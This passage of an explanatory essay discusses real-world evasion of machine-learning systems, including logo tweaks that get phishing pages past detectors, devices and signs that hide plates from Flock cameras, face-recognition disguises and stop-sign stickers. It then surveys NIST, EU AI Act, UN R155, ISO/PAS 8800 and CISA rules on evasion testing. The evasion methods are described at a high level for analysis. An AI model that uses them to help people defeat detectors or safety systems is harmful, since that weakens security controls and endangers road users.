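Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on evasion has moved away from what attackers do. An attacker wants a result using as few resources as possible and often gets it through guesswork and knowledge of the target. Their evidence includes phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The attackers had made simple changes, such as cropping or blurring a company's logo, to get past a commercial detector that compares the pages with the real sites.

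The military examples fit this argument, as do the spammers who padded their mail with innocent words in the early 2000s. Opponents of license-plate cameras use even simpler methods. OPB describes a man who blocks a Flock camera by holding up a sign on a rake. *YouTuber Invents Device That Hides License Plates From Flock Cameras* (Hughes, 2026) describes a pane of smart glass that obscures the plate only when the car passes a camera. Neither method fools a model, since a person looking at the picture could not read the plate either.

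Research on physical attacks gives further reasons to doubt that attackers would copy published methods. RAND notes that studies of new attacks often ignore whether anyone could carry them out, and that an enemy is unlikely to be able to add noise directly to a remote sensor. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested physical disguises in real-life conditions and concluded that digital perturbations are effective but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

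noRecognition is an exception, because Swearingen used a long automated search to attack cameras that police use every day. The border of Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggests that such exceptions may become more common, since AI assistants can now do most of the technical work. But even at $100, a computed border costs more than a sign on a rake.

The usual reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that successful attacks may leave no record. This applies especially to plate cameras, because if the software fails to detect a car, it creates no entry and the operator has nothing to investigate. A misread plate does create an entry, but it looks like an ordinary mistake. Circuit Magazine cites a 2024 analysis by a California police department that found misread plates in 71% of the alerts Flock sent. Jalopnik's statement that cameras in Roseville, California, read only 29% of plates correctly probably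 comes from the same analysis. If so, Jalopnik applied a figure for alerts to all readings. An alert requires a match with a list of wanted vehicles, and real matches are rare, so even a low rate of misreadings can produce most of the alerts. A deliberately caused misreading would be hard to spot among so many ordinary ones.

There is no known confirmed case of an attacker causing a road crash by fooling a car's machine-learning model. Crashes leave damage, witnesses and often recorded data, so investigators would probably have found a case by now if such attacks were common. A few could have gone unnoticed, because an investigator would have to suspect the model, obtain the camera images and recognise a sticker or stain as deliberate. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has easier methods, such as removing a stop sign.

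### What builders have to test

Some official documents on AI security only describe evasion, while others require developers to protect against it. A requirement to run a specific test would go further, because it would have to specify which attacks a system must withstand and how often.

The US standards agency NIST published its current taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy defines evasion, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge, and describes defences such as adversarial training and randomised smoothing, along with their limits. It gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary, but it is voluntary and does not require testing.

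Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Their protections must include, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. The Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they define in advance, but it does not prescribe a particular evasion attack, perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate.

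The Act's original timetable applied these duties from August 2026 to the uses on its high-risk list, which includes safety components in water and electricity supply, and from August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval law. The Act only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing further rules under that law. For now, the main security rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. Before a vehicle can be approved for sale, its manufacturer must assess the risks of cyberattack, protect the vehicle and test whether the protections work. Manufacturers must also monitor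 attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year.

Regulation 155's list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, but it does not name adversarial examples. A manufacturer could reasonably treat a sticker on a stop sign as the same kind of threat, and would then have to test its protections against such stickers. The regulation prescribes no such test, however, so whether one is done largely depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and the authority that reviews it.

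ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It helps developers to identify errors in a model's output that could lead to dangerous behaviour and to collect evidence that the vehicle is safe. It deals mainly with unintended errors, leaving deliberate attacks largely to separate cybersecurity standards, and sets no evasion test that a vehicle must pass.

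The US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves in industrial plants. The guidance treats manipulation of AI systems as a risk. It advises operators to test AI systems before use, keep people responsible for safety decisions and plan for the AI to fail. The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum standard for resisting evasion attacks.

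None of these five documents prescribes a specific evasion test, even where the law requires testing. Developers are largely free to choose the attack, and the result depends on their choice. Most manufacturers could report a good result by using the published sticker attacks that mostly failed on commercial cars. An attack computed on the car's own detector and designed to work throughout the approach to the sign would be a much harder test.
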